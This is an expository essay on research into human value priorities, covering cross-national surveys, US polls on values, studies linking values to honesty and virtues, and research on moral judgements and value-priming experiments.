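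These comparisons use national averages, which cancel out much of the disagreement among individuals. Two countries can have nearly identical averages even if people within each disagree strongly. To find out how much of the variation is national, researchers have to compare the differences between countries with the differences between people in the same country.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared values across countries using three data sets that measured values in different ways. In the first, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries answered Schwartz's original questionnaire. In the second, representative samples from 19 European countries, totaling 42,359 people, answered Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. The third was the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between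 countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. Values related to autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere.

If a value belongs to a national culture, people in the same country should largely agree about it, and people in different countries should disagree. Only conformity showed signs of this pattern. That fits the earlier results from Africa, where conformity ranked first instead of benevolence.

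A common way to express the split is the intraclass correlation, which in its simplest form is:

**share of variation between countries = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)**

In Schwartz and Bardi's data on teachers, the countries' average ratings of security had a standard deviation of 0.39. Squaring this gives a variance between countries of 0.15. If the standard deviation among teachers in the same country were 0.8, a figure assumed here for illustration, the variance within countries would be 0.64. About 19% of the total variance would then lie between countries and 81% within them.

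The same invented figure can be used to work out what Singapore's high average for security would mean for individuals. That average is more than one standard deviation above the baseline, measured by the spread of national averages. But if the ratings follow a bell curve, a teacher picked at random in Singapore would rate security higher than a teacher picked at random in a typical country only about two times in three, compared with half the time if the countries were identical. Nationality is therefore a weak guide to a person's priorities, even where national averages clearly differ.

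### Faith, freedom and patriotism among Americans

Opinion polls usually ask about values in everyday words and make people choose among them. Gallup's *'Family' Top Value for Americans* describes an April 2025 survey for the company's American Values Index with Aspen Ideas. More than 2,000 US adults marked all the values on a list of 23 that were important to them, then chose up to three of those as the most important.

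More than eight in ten adults surveyed marked respect, family, trustworthiness and freedom as important. When asked to choose their top three values, 49% included family, and no other value got more than 30%. Respect fell out of the top five. Only half of the adults called faith important, but more than half of those put it in their top three, making it one of the five most common choices at 26%.

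Faith also divided the parties more than any other value. It was a top-three choice for 48% of Republicans, 21% of independents and 11% of Democrats. Republicans were more likely than the others to choose freedom, while Democrats and independents were more likely to choose respect and kindness. The share choosing freedom rose with age, from 20% of people under 30 to about 30% of those between 30 and 64 and 40% of those 65 or over. Family was the most popular value in the country, but among people who attend religious services every week, more chose faith (76%) than family (65%).

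In October 2026, Gallup and With Honor, a US political organisation, published a poll on which values the country most needs. More than 3,000 adults from Gallup's panel answered in May. According to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *New Poll Reveals Sharp Divide On Patriotism Between Political Parties* (2026), 46% of Republicans put patriotism among their top three, compared with 15% of independents and 6% of Democrats. This was the widest gap between the parties in the survey. Gallup's figures for equality were nearly the reverse, with 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans choosing it, according to Koenfucius's *Aligned, but with whom?* (2026).

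The most common choices overall were less divisive ones: honesty (34%), responsibility (32%) and integrity (31%). Republicans leaned towards responsibility as well as patriotism, and Democrats towards fairness and kindness as well as equality. Gallup found "little consensus" about which of the values the country needs more of, according to its summary as quoted by Sharper Iron (2026), a Christian website. If everyone had picked three of the 12 values at random, each would have received 25%, which is only moderately below honesty's share.

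The question about the country's needs is a poor measure of personal priorities. If a Democrat and a Republican value patriotism equally, the Republican may still choose it because he thinks it is disappearing, while the Democrat leaves it out because she thinks there is already plenty. The Aspen survey, in which people reported what mattered to them personally, is better evidence that the parties rank values differently.

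### How the question changes the amount of disagreement

Asking people to pick three values can also make a small difference look huge. If every Republican ranked patriotism third out of 12 values and every Democrat ranked it a close fourth, the poll would show 100% of Republicans choosing patriotism and no Democrats. The actual 40-point gap probably didn't arise this way, since people within each party differ, but the percentages don't show how much more one party cares about patriotism than the other.

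When people can endorse as many values as they like, the parties look very similar. A poll by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and Starts With Us, a nonprofit that tries to reduce political division, found that about nine in ten Democrats and nine in ten Republicans considered compassion, fairness and personal responsibility important. Only about a third of each party saw those values in the other, as Capitol City Now's *Democrats and Republicans share core values but still distrust each other* reports. Americans may therefore underestimate what they have in common. But this kind of question doesn't measure which values people put first. The father's son and daughter would both call autonomy and safety important, and such a poll would miss any difference in how they rank the two.

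The same problem affects questions about division. In August 2024, Gallup (2024) asked people whether Americans are united and in agreement about the most important values or greatly divided. Eighty per cent chose "greatly divided" and 18% chose "united". Anyone who thought Americans were somewhat divided had to exaggerate or decline to answer. In the 2026 poll, 76% said that at least one value on the list was widely shared, but they didn't agree on which. Freedom was the most common answer, at 38%. Gallup also found that 79% thought respecting different values mattered more than sharing the same ones, including 84% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans.

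These answers are consistent, since a person can believe that the country is badly divided, that everyone in it still values freedom, and that people should respect each other's priorities. But a newspaper could cite one question to argue that Americans have nothing in common and another to argue that they agree about nearly everything.

### Lip service, scales and averages

All these surveys rely on what people say about themselves, and people may claim to care about what they think they ought to care about. Schwartz and Bardi reply mainly that questionnaire ratings are related to behaviour in the ways the theory predicts. They cite studies from a wide range of countries, on subjects including voting, occupational choice, religious observance, consumer purchases and delinquency. They also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who tend to present themselves in a flattering light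 don't give values higher ratings than others do.

This is good evidence that differences between people's ratings reflect real differences in what they value, but weaker evidence for the common order. Suppose everyone exaggerated the importance of benevolence by one point. The people who cared most about it would still rate it highest, and the ratings would predict who helps others just as well. But benevolence could now rank above values that matter more to people. So some of the agreement that benevolence comes first and power last could be agreement about what is respectable to say. If societies teach the values they need, which is Schwartz and Bardi's own explanation for the common order, we should expect some of this.

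Differences in how people use rating scales are probably a smaller problem, since researchers can correct for a tendency to give high or low ratings. A subtler problem is that people may judge themselves against those around them. A woman who lives among very obedient people might report only moderate conformity, even if she would seem extremely obedient elsewhere. Differences between countries would then look smaller than they are. Fischer and Schwartz tested for both effects and ruled them out as explanations of their results.

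The original questionnaire also suits some people better than others, because it asks them to rate abstract words, without context, on a complicated numerical scale. Schwartz and Bardi accept that this is inappropriate for some of the world's population. The largest samples are of teachers and students, who are used to such tasks. These samples are also the least typical, because teachers and students have more schooling than the general public.

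An average can describe hardly anyone, even when people answer a survey honestly and carefully. In the 2026 poll, Republicans chose patriotism more than four times as often as equality, and Democrats chose equality about seven times as often as patriotism. The midpoint between the two parties' figures is 26% for patriotism and 27% for equality. Both are close to the 25% that random choices would produce, so someone who saw only the midpoints would think that the two values were about equally popular and that neither aroused strong feelings.

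## Studies of how value priorities change the way virtues are shown

Surveys can show which values people put first, but people with different priorities may also differ in how they show honesty, gratitude or kindness. Cardiff University's *Values and Virtues in Philosophy and Psychology* (2024) describes a flyer from a British election candidate who said he valued humanitarianism and wanted to spend the country's whole foreign aid budget on filling potholes. The essay suggests that he might have used the word because it sounds good, had a peculiar idea of what humanitarianism requires, or sincerely valued it but thought that promising to fill potholes would win votes.

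### Which comes first, the value or the virtue?

Most writers on the subject assume that virtues express a person's values. In a book on the theory and measurement of virtue, Jennifer Cole Wright, Michael Warren and Nancy Snow argue that values supply the motivation from which virtues develop. On this view, someone who cares about other people's welfare starts by trying to help them, and with practice comes to do it reliably and well. The psychologist Blaine Fowers holds that people need virtues to realise their values fully. For example, a parent who cares a great deal about fairness may still need patience to treat two quarrelling children fairly.

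The philosopher Robin Dillon suggests that a person's virtues can also influence her values. She thinks that arrogance "perverts our ability to value". An arrogant man might see little worth in anything that doesn't reflect well on him. If that is right, humility may help people value things properly. The psychologist Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso has set out many ways in which intellectual humility could be related to altruism, benevolence and universalism.

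Both accounts could be true of the same person, but they make correlations hard to interpret. If humble people rate universalism highly, valuing it may have made them humble, or their humility may have led them to value it.

Philosophers also disagree about which values a virtuous person needs. Michael Slote organises the virtues around universal benevolence and caring, which seems to leave little room for a virtuous person who puts achievement first. Christine Swanton thinks there are as many relevant values as there are virtues, which leaves more room for such a person. Psychologists tend to avoid this question because they prefer to describe what people value without judging it. But anyone who calls a trait a virtue is judging it to be good.

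### Twenty-four strengths and six virtues

The psychologists Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman published the best-known classification of virtues in 2004. It groups 24 character strengths, which are positive traits such as kindness and curiosity, under six virtues. Their followers often call the strengths "values in action", but hardly anyone had compared them with Schwartz's values before *Character Strengths as “Values in Action”* (Lavy and Benish-Weisman, 2021) proposed how the two schemes might fit together.

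| Virtue | Strengths | Proposed group of values |
|---|---|---|
| Transcendence | Gratitude, hope, humour, spirituality, appreciation of beauty and excellence | Self-transcendence |
| Humanity | Love, kindness, social intelligence | Self-transcendence |
| Temperance | Forgiveness, modesty, prudence, self-regulation | Conservation |
| Justice | Fairness, leadership, teamwork | Conservation |
| Courage | Bravery, persistence, honesty, zest | Openness to change, in part |
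| Wisdom | Creativity, curiosity, love of learning, judgement, perspective | No single group |

No virtue matches self-enhancement, because Peterson and Seligman included only traits they considered morally good, whereas Schwartz included whatever goals people have, good or bad. Honesty is also hard to place. Peterson and Seligman put it under courage, as if the main difficulty were telling the truth when it is risky, but Schwartz's questionnaire counts "honest" towards benevolence, as part of treating the people around us well. Lavy and Benish-Weisman regard honesty's connection with openness to change as loose.

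The six virtues are the weakest part of Peterson and Seligman's classification. If they were real groupings, people with one strength in a group would tend to have the others. Researchers who tested this statistically found different groupings. A mapping from virtues to values is therefore only a starting point, and even the value linked to a single strength is open to dispute. Peterson and Seligman linked gratitude to security, because it strengthens the relationships that protect people, while Lavy and Benish-Weisman linked it to self-transcendence.

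Lavy and Benish-Weisman expected pupils who valued other people's welfare to be more grateful, and grateful pupils to be more helpful and more popular. They tested this on Israeli teenagers, 161 ninth-graders at a Jewish school and 344 eleventh-graders at four schools, about a third of them Arab. The pupils rated their own values and gratitude, then picked out classmates who cooperated or whom others liked.

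The correlation between self-transcendence and gratitude was 0.12 in the younger group, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. It was 0.13 in the older group, which means that differences in values accounted for less than 2% of the differences in gratitude. Grateful pupils were somewhat more popular, with correlations of 0.28 in the younger group and 0.14 in the older one. Among the older pupils, the evidence that gratitude connects values with helpfulness was only borderline. Because the pupils answered everything at about the same time, the study can't show whether values lead to gratitude or gratitude leads to values.

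### Cheating and lying

Psychologists have studied honesty mostly by looking at dishonesty. In *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, Feldman, Chao and colleagues combined 12 samples totaling 105,928 people, most of them from two large international surveys. Participants rated their values and judged acts such as taking a bribe, cheating on taxes, buying stolen goods or claiming credit for a colleague's work.

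The researchers then looked at behaviour. They paid 135 people in India ten US cents to complete an online survey and offered two cents more to anyone living in the European Union. They told participants that they could not check locations, but they could, so they knew who had lied. They also ran the Facebook posts of 1,024 people through a formula that estimates dishonesty from wording, such as infrequent use of "I". The table shows how each group of values correlated with dishonest attitudes or conduct.

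| Group of values | Accepting unethical acts | Lying for the bonus | Signs of dishonesty on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Openness to change | 0.20 | Negative in one analysis | 0.08 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.25 | No clear link | −0.07 |
| Conservation | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.09 |

Self-enhancement correlates with more dishonesty in every column, but much more weakly for behaviour than for attitudes. For example, the correlation would be 0.20 if 60% of the people in the top half for self-enhancement lied and 40% of those in the bottom half did. The Facebook figures are even smaller, partly because the formula detects lies only crudely. In earlier tests it was right at most 67% of the time, compared with 52% for human judges.

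Feldman and colleagues think that self-transcendence and conservation restrain people from different kinds of wrongdoing. They expect concern for others (self-transcendence) to matter most when an act has a victim, and respect for rules (conservation) to matter most when an act breaks a norm without hurting anyone in particular. Because lying in the bonus test harmed nobody identifiable, they predicted beforehand that conservation would have the stronger effect, and it did. But the test had few participants, and on Facebook the two groups of values had almost equal effects. The idea is plausible, and it would mean that two people can be equally honest on average but give in to different temptations.

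People also combine values in ways that a single correlation does not show. *Being good to look good* used data on more than 40,000 people from the 2004 European Social Survey, treating benevolence and universalism as signs of moral character, and power and achievement as signs of wanting a good reputation. Among people who wanted a good reputation, those who claimed a better character were more likely to have double standards, meaning that their concern for others showed more in how they judged rule-breaking than in how rarely they broke rules themselves.

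### Helping, and not harming

People can avoid doing wrong without doing much good. In *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* (2021), Myyry, Helkama and colleagues asked 758 university students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal which good and bad deeds on a list they had done. The deeds included lifting a pram onto a bus, buying fair trade bananas, cheating in an exam and secretly reading a partner's text messages.

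Students who valued self-enhancement reported more wrongdoing of every kind, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.22. Surprisingly, self-transcendence had almost no correlation with helping (0.01), though a weak link (0.11) appeared after the researchers controlled for gender, age and country. Students who favoured conservation reported fewer bad deeds but also fewer good ones, so their virtue may consist largely of avoiding wrongdoing. Those who favoured openness to change reported more of both, either because they did more or because they were more willing to report what they did.

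These figures depend heavily on the list. Only 14% of the Finnish students had recently stood up for someone being bullied, compared with 68% of the Estonians, and the difference may reflect how much bullying each group saw. The sample was also 82% women, and nobody checked the answers.

Some earlier studies found that people who prize conformity act less on their other values, presumably because they look to others for guidance. But Myyry and colleagues found no such effect in any of the four countries, nor did a 2017 study by Schwartz and others.

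*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 703 people in Poland, who said how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday acts. The acts were not chosen for their moral interest. Most links with values were weak. The correlation was 0.36 between tradition and saying a blessing at meals, and 0.25 between concern for nature and changing a habit to protect the environment. When the researchers added up the ten acts most closely linked to each value, the correlations rose to between 0.25 and 0.45. Those are probably overestimates, because the researchers picked the ten acts using the same data.

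In a second study, a phone app prompted 374 people seven times a day for a week. They reported what they had been doing in the previous 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. The researchers analysed 9,416 acts that people had chosen freely and picked out those with an unusually strong link to a value. For 14 of the 17 most common activities, people often gave importance to two or more values. When people cleaned the house or washed clothes, for instance, 36% of the strong links were to caring for people close to them and 19% to doing what someone else expected. When they talked with strangers, the links were spread across benevolence (21%), universalism (18%) and forming one's own opinions (15%).

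Participants sometimes misunderstood the app's questions, though. They linked "help someone you did not know" most often to their jobs, and Skimina and colleagues suspect that many understood it partly as doing what was expected of them.

### When the same value calls for different acts

An act can serve several values, and people can act on the same value in different ways. Psychologists call the concrete acts that someone associates with a value its instantiations. The election candidate, for example, may have sincerely valued humanitarianism but had an unusual idea of what it involves. Two people may rank honesty equally highly, but one may think first of being open with a partner and the other of handing in a lost wallet.

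In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. For honesty, 21 of the 36 British participants mentioned relationships, while no example came up that often in Brazil or India. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians.

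Answers also varied widely within each country. The researchers asked about 23 values, but found only seven examples in Brazil, seven in Britain and none in India that at least half of that country's participants had mentioned. The Indian answers were often hard to interpret, so comparisons with India are less reliable.

In a second study, 677 students in Brazil and Britain matched examples to values. Brazilians chose the intended value for 94 of 138 examples and the British for 110 of 137, so people usually recognised an example even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Among the exceptions was "Living your own life and not following the crowd", which 84% of the Brazilians matched to self-discipline and 83% of the British to freedom. Overall, people seem to differ more in what a value brings to mind than in what they would accept as an example of it. Someone who doesn't tell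 a friend an unwelcome truth may care about honesty as much as anyone but not have thought of the conversation as a test of it.

Beliefs about what an act expresses can reverse the effect of a value. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, give the example of electric cars. People who care about nature will favour them if they think the cars are cleaner than the alternatives and dislike them if they think the cars do more harm.

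To test this, they asked 1,724 people, mostly Americans, about hiring an immigrant for a computing job. Some participants read that he had suffered discrimination, and others that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. In the first group, each extra point that people gave to equality and justice on a six-point scale was associated with an attitude to hiring him 0.46 points more favourable on a seven-point scale. In the second group, it was associated with an attitude 0.32 points less favourable. The direction also reversed for personal security in a case about sharing a ride with a stranger (0.22 and −0.28) and, more weakly, for obeying rules in a case about a training course (0.16 and −0.08).

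This is good evidence that values don't lead directly to particular acts. It doesn't show how much everyday disagreement comes from such beliefs, because the two groups received different facts about the applicant. People who disagree in real life often have the same facts and interpret them differently.

### A reference for a friend

None of these studies compared equally honest people with different priorities, so the following case only illustrates how priorities might affect honesty.

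Marta used to run an accounts office where her friend Paul worked. He was patient with clients, but he missed deadlines and often made mistakes. A charity that pays for sick children to travel to hospital is considering hiring him as its bookkeeper and asks Marta for a candid reference.

If Marta ranks benevolence highest, she thinks first of Paul. Before writing anything, she tells him she can't recommend him as a bookkeeper and offers to recommend him for work with clients instead. If he still wants the reference, she describes his patience at length and his mistakes briefly, adding that he did better when a colleague checked his figures.

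If universalism is her top priority, she gives as much weight to people she has never met, such as the children and the other applicants, as to people she knows. She describes the mistakes and missed deadlines in full, even if the charity hasn't asked about them, and writes what she would write about a stranger.

If she ranks achievement highest, she wants to do the task well by her profession's standards and to be known as a good judge of staff. She writes an exact and rather cool reference, stating how often Paul's accounts needed correcting and which deadlines he missed, and she checks the old records before sending it.

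In each case the charity learns that Paul made mistakes, but Marta's priorities affect how much she says unprompted, what she dwells on and whom she speaks to first. Her beliefs matter too. If the benevolent Marta expects Paul to be miserable in a job he can't do, she may, for his sake, be as blunt as the universalist Marta.

### Are these versions of honesty or failures of it?

A critic might say that honesty has no benevolent or ambitious versions, and that people who talk as if it does are excusing dishonesty. Suppose the benevolent Marta leaves out the mistakes and writes only that Paul is patient and well liked. Every sentence is true, but she knows the charity will probably conclude that his bookkeeping was sound. Under a definition that Feldman and colleagues borrow, a person is dishonest if she knowingly sends a message meant to create a false belief. If Marta intends this, she has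 been dishonest, and the critic is right that she has put friendship above honesty.

Benevolent people may be especially prone to this. Feldman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that benevolence might not stop people from doing wrong for someone close to them, such as stealing to support a sick friend.

The achievement version is open to an objection about motive. If Marta tells the truth only because a misleading reference could damage her name, she may well mislead the charity when nobody could find out. A virtue is a settled disposition, so honesty that depends on the risk of being caught isn't a virtue. The bonus test gives this objection some support, since people who valued self-enhancement lied more often when they had reason to think nobody could check. But the link was modest, and in the attitude surveys the desire for power accounted for most of the effect of self-enhancement.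 An ambitious person who thinks good work includes accurate references has a reason to be accurate even when nobody is looking.

Even if the universalist version is completely honest, Paul could fairly call Marta unkind if she sends the charity a full list of his errors without warning him. The critic might reply that a fully virtuous person would be both honest and kind, by speaking to Paul first and then telling the charity what it needs to know. That is probably the best course, but Marta would still have to decide how much to volunteer, and people who agree that she must not mislead anyone could reasonably decide differently.

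The critic's objection therefore rules out some versions but not all. Marta has failed in honesty if she means the charity to believe something false, or if she would have written something misleading had nobody been able to check. Whether a letter misleads depends partly on local custom. In a profession where referees praise everyone, an experienced reader may take silence about a bookkeeper's accuracy as a warning, so a letter that would mislead one employer could be clear to another.

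## Studies of how value priorities affect moral judgements

Marta's priorities affected the reference she wrote for Paul. They might also affect how she judges other people's conduct, including acts that have nothing to do with her, such as a stranger's divorce. Most of the evidence on such judgements is correlational, so it doesn't establish cause and effect. A few psychologists have therefore tried to change people's values and then looked for effects.

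### Divorce, abortion and euthanasia in eight countries

Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, studied 1,456 university students in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The students rated suicide, euthanasia, prostitution, divorce and abortion from 1 (not wrong at all) to 5 (extremely wrong). National averages ranged from 2.12 in Finland to 3.83 in the Philippines.

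The students also rated how important each of 22 or 23 of Schwartz's values was to them, and how far their society expected them to strive for it. For each set of ratings, the researchers subtracted each student's average for conservation from the average for openness to change. They gave a second version of the questionnaire, with different values, to different students to check the results from the first.

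Students who personally put openness above conservation judged the five acts more leniently. The correlation with strictness was −0.38 in the first version and −0.53 in the second. What students thought society expected of them was barely correlated with strictness (−0.10 and −0.01). Adding personal values to a model that already included gender, age, religiosity, political leaning and a tendency to give everything high ratings raised the share of variation explained from 10% to 19% in the first version and from 16% to 31% in the second.

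Society's expectations did predict judgements when the researchers averaged them by country. Students were stricter in countries where people generally felt that they were supposed to value conservation. Vauclair and colleagues explain that each person's idea of what society expects depends on their own experience, and that averaging removes these individual differences. They conclude that people have absorbed shared norms, which then guide their moral attitudes. But the study covered only eight countries, and the national averages for personal and expected values were closely correlated (0.85 and 0.67). The researchers therefore could not put both into one analysis, so the data can't show which of them matters.

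The choice of acts also made a strong result more likely, because earlier research had linked this pair of values to attitudes about personal and sexual matters. Someone who says they value tradition and that divorce is wrong may be expressing much the same conviction in both answers.

### Excuses among orthodox and secular Israelis

The same value priority can also be associated with different moral judgements in different communities. In *Religious and secular roads to justify wrongdoing*, Sverdlik and Rechter (2020) studied moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the excuses that allow people to do wrong without condemning themselves. People may compare what they did with something worse, play down the damage, blame the victim or shift responsibility to someone else.

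The researchers asked 333 Jewish students in Israel how far they agreed with 24 statements of this kind, such as "Insults don't really hurt anyone". They grouped the students by the school they had attended, since they thought upbringing might shape moral outlook more than present affiliation does. Secular state schools had taught 176 of them, and 117 had gone to independent orthodox schools, which spend more time on religious texts and less on other subjects. The researchers left the other 40, who had gone to religious state schools, out of the comparison. The table shows how each group of values correlated with accepting excuses.

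| Group of values | Orthodox students | Secular students |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Self-enhancement (power only) | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Conservation | −0.17 | 0.10 |
| Openness to change | 0.32 | −0.12 |

Students who cared about others' welfare accepted fewer excuses in both the orthodox and secular groups. Orthodox students who favoured conservation also accepted fewer, while those who favoured openness accepted more. Among secular students, the effects of conservation and openness were too small to distinguish from chance. The orthodox result for conservation was borderline, but became statistically significant once the researchers controlled for gender. The two communities were about equally ready to accept excuses, averaging 2.17 (orthodox) and 2.14 (secular) on a five-point scale.

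Sverdlik and Rechter think the difference comes from what each community regards as good behaviour. An orthodox woman who insists on going her own way is rejecting her group and may need excuses for it, while a secular woman who does the same breaks no rule. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not record what anyone had done, so it can't show that the orthodox students who valued openness had more to excuse. The effect was also small. Letting the link between conservation and excuses differ between the two communities explained an extra 1.5% of the variation in excuses, and doing the same for openness explained an extra 4.3%.

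### Killing one person to save several

Psychologists have often studied moral judgement with sacrificial dilemmas, in which people decide whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. In a survey of 307 people, those with stronger concerns about harm were less willing to accept the killing, as were those with stronger concerns about purity, and the two concerns explained similar amounts of the differences between people. Those who put more weight on loyalty to their own group were more willing to accept it. This suggests that several concerns influence a judgement even when the question is about killing. These concerns come from moral foundations theory, a scheme of basic moral concerns separate from Schwartz's circle, so the result doesn't translate directly into his ten values.

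People in different countries can respond to the details of a dilemma in much the same way. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad et al. (2020) put three sacrificial dilemmas to 70,000 people. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, although the level of acceptance varied. Awad et al. attribute the shared order to basic ways of thinking rather than cultural norms. National differences in values may help explain the varying levels, but they evidently don't change the order.

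People who accept the sacrifice do not necessarily put everyone's welfare first, even though their choice fits the utilitarian view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that these dilemmas reveal little or nothing about utilitarian judgement. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015) supports this with evidence that accepting sacrifices has very little relation to a genuinely utilitarian outlook. The survey's finding about group loyalty also supports it, since a person who cared equally about everyone would have no special loyalty to her own group.

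The Moral Machine, built by researchers based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned such dilemmas into an online game about driverless cars. Players saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in ways such as size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. By the time the results appeared in *Nature* in 2018, the site had collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players generally spared humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their players' choices into three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the preference for saving humans over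 pets was weakest in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America.

The players chose to visit the site and were mostly young, male and college-educated, so even 40 million decisions don't represent the populations of these countries. The game also didn't measure how players ranked their values. Its results are good evidence that judgements vary between places, but not that value priorities cause the variation.

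The main criticism of the experiment is that forced choices between victims are a poor guide to policy. Players who believed a car should ignore age and status couldn't say so. They still had to choose a victim each time, and their choices could look like a preference for the young. The game also made every death certain, whereas designers of real cars mostly deal with small risks, as when they decide how much room a car should leave when passing a cyclist.

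### Weighing the principles of medical ethics

Doctors and medical students often learn to analyse hard cases with four principles: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and acting justly. If people weight these principles differently, their weights should help predict their decisions. Page (2012) tested this in *The four principles* with 94 first-year psychology students in Australia, adding confidentiality and truth-telling to the original four.

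The students rated how strongly they preferred one principle to the other in each of the 15 possible pairs, on a scale from 1 to 9. To see how such answers become weights, suppose a student compares only three principles. She considers autonomy twice as important as justice, and justice three times as important as truth-telling. If she is consistent, she also considers autonomy six times as important as truth-telling. Each number in the table is the importance of the row's principle divided by that of the column's principle.

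| | Autonomy | Justice | Truth-telling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Justice | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Truth-telling | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.1 |

The weights add up to 1 and have the same ratios as her answers. Real answers are rarely this consistent. For example, if she had called autonomy only twice as important as truth-telling, no set of weights would fit all three answers exactly. The method then uses the table's principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. Her weights would become about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.17.

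A consistency ratio measures how inconsistent the answers are, from 0 for perfect consistency to 1 for random answers. That single slip would give a ratio of about 0.12, just above the recommended maximum of 0.10. The students in Page's study averaged 0.32.

Non-maleficence received the highest average weight (0.25) and truth-telling the lowest (0.12), with the other four at 0.15 or 0.16. Individuals differed a great deal, with one student giving non-maleficence 0.48 and another giving it 0.07 and confidentiality 0.47. The students also judged someone's actions in four medical cases. One involved a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses, and another involved a doctor whose right to confidentiality conflicted with the possible risk to his patients.

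None of the 24 correlations between weights and judgements was statistically significant, and the largest was only 0.17 in size. Even in the case about a patient's right to end their own life, the weight on autonomy correlated at just 0.12 with the students' judgements. The weights were no better at predicting what students said they would do themselves.

Page concludes that people say they value these principles but don't use them directly when they decide. That may be right, but the null result could have other explanations. With 94 people, a measured correlation of 0.12 could reflect a true one anywhere between about −0.08 and 0.32, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The inconsistent answers also suggest that the weights were imprecise, which would make any real link harder to detect.

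Two students who put autonomy first and gave it equal weight could also reach opposite verdicts on the transfusion, one because she thinks parents should decide for their child and the other because she wants the child to live to make his own decisions. Page suggests that the details of a case may also change the weight people give each principle. In an earlier study she cites, Israeli social workers most often ranked the protection of life first (45%), but they changed the importance of their principles from case to case.

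### When the case matters more than the person

In *Personal and situational values predict ethical reasoning*, Strack and Gennerich compared the influence of a situation with that of a person's own values. They asked 132 people in Germany, recruited outside the university, to imagine acting in seven situations. Each situation involved two opposing values, and the imagined act favoured one of them. Participants then rated ten possible justifications, such as duty, the best outcome for everyone, or their own benefit.

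People who favoured self-transcendence tended to prefer arguments about the best outcome for everyone, and people who favoured tradition tended to prefer arguments from duty, but these links were weak. On a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, the figure was 0.45 for the situation, and 0.06 (not statistically significant) and 0.08 for the two dimensions of personal values. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the figure for situations combines many more comparisons. If neither situations nor values had any effect, the figures would still be about 0.20 for situations and 0.03 for values. Even allowing for this, situations had a much larger effect.

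Strack and Gennerich infer that people with different values will struggle to persuade one another, and recommend arguing from principles that fit the other side's values. The advice is sensible, but such small effects give little reason to think these disagreements are hopeless.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had proposed in 1986 that how people reason about a conflict depends on how close together they rank the values involved. If one value matters much less to them, they can play it down and reach a verdict quickly. They think in a more complex way, acknowledging both sides and working out a trade-off, when both values are important to them and nearly equal. The size of the gap therefore matters as well as the order. The old man's daughter and son each put one value a full point above the other on the corrected scale, in opposite directions, so both might decide quickly. A third child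 who rated security and self-direction equally would probably agonise over the decision, and her priorities would not help predict it.

### Experiments that change or activate values

Researchers can test whether values cause judgements by manipulating the values, mainly in two ways. Some try to change how important a value is to people. Others use priming, which briefly brings a value to mind without necessarily making it more important.

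Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, tried both with students at Cardiff University. In the first of five experiments, 175 students ranked 16 values. Most then saw invented rankings in which fellow students put one of Schwartz's four larger groups of values first, and wrote down why students might do so. A control group did a memory task instead. Everyone then ranked another 16 values.

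Students who had read that their peers put self-transcendence first moved other self-transcendence values up by an average of 2.3 places and self-enhancement values down by 2.6. They barely moved openness and conservation values. Raising some values in a ranking forces others down, but almost all of the drop was in self-enhancement values, which are opposite self-transcendence in Schwartz's circle, as his theory predicts. The students may have been conforming to what they thought their peers believed, although only nine of them voiced any suspicion about the experiment's purpose.

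The other four experiments primed values with word tasks. In the one closest to moral judgement, 116 students compared themselves with the average student on 20 good and 20 bad traits. Compared with a control group, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words such as "humble" were less inclined to deny having faults, while those who had read words about excitement were more inclined to deny them. Neither set of words changed how highly students rated their good traits. In two other experiments, students primed with security cleaned up faster after using a leaky pen and were less curious about the answers to quiz questions than students primed with self-direction. But neither primed group differed clearly from students who had seen neutral words.

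The fifth experiment produced much larger effects. Students who had sorted words about achievement found more words in a puzzle than those who had sorted words about benevolence (a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations), but offered less unpaid help to the researcher (about 1.6). Such large effects would be surprising after a short word task, and other psychologists have failed to reproduce several well-known priming experiments from the same period. Maio and colleagues did not ask participants in any of their experiments to judge whether an act was right or wrong.

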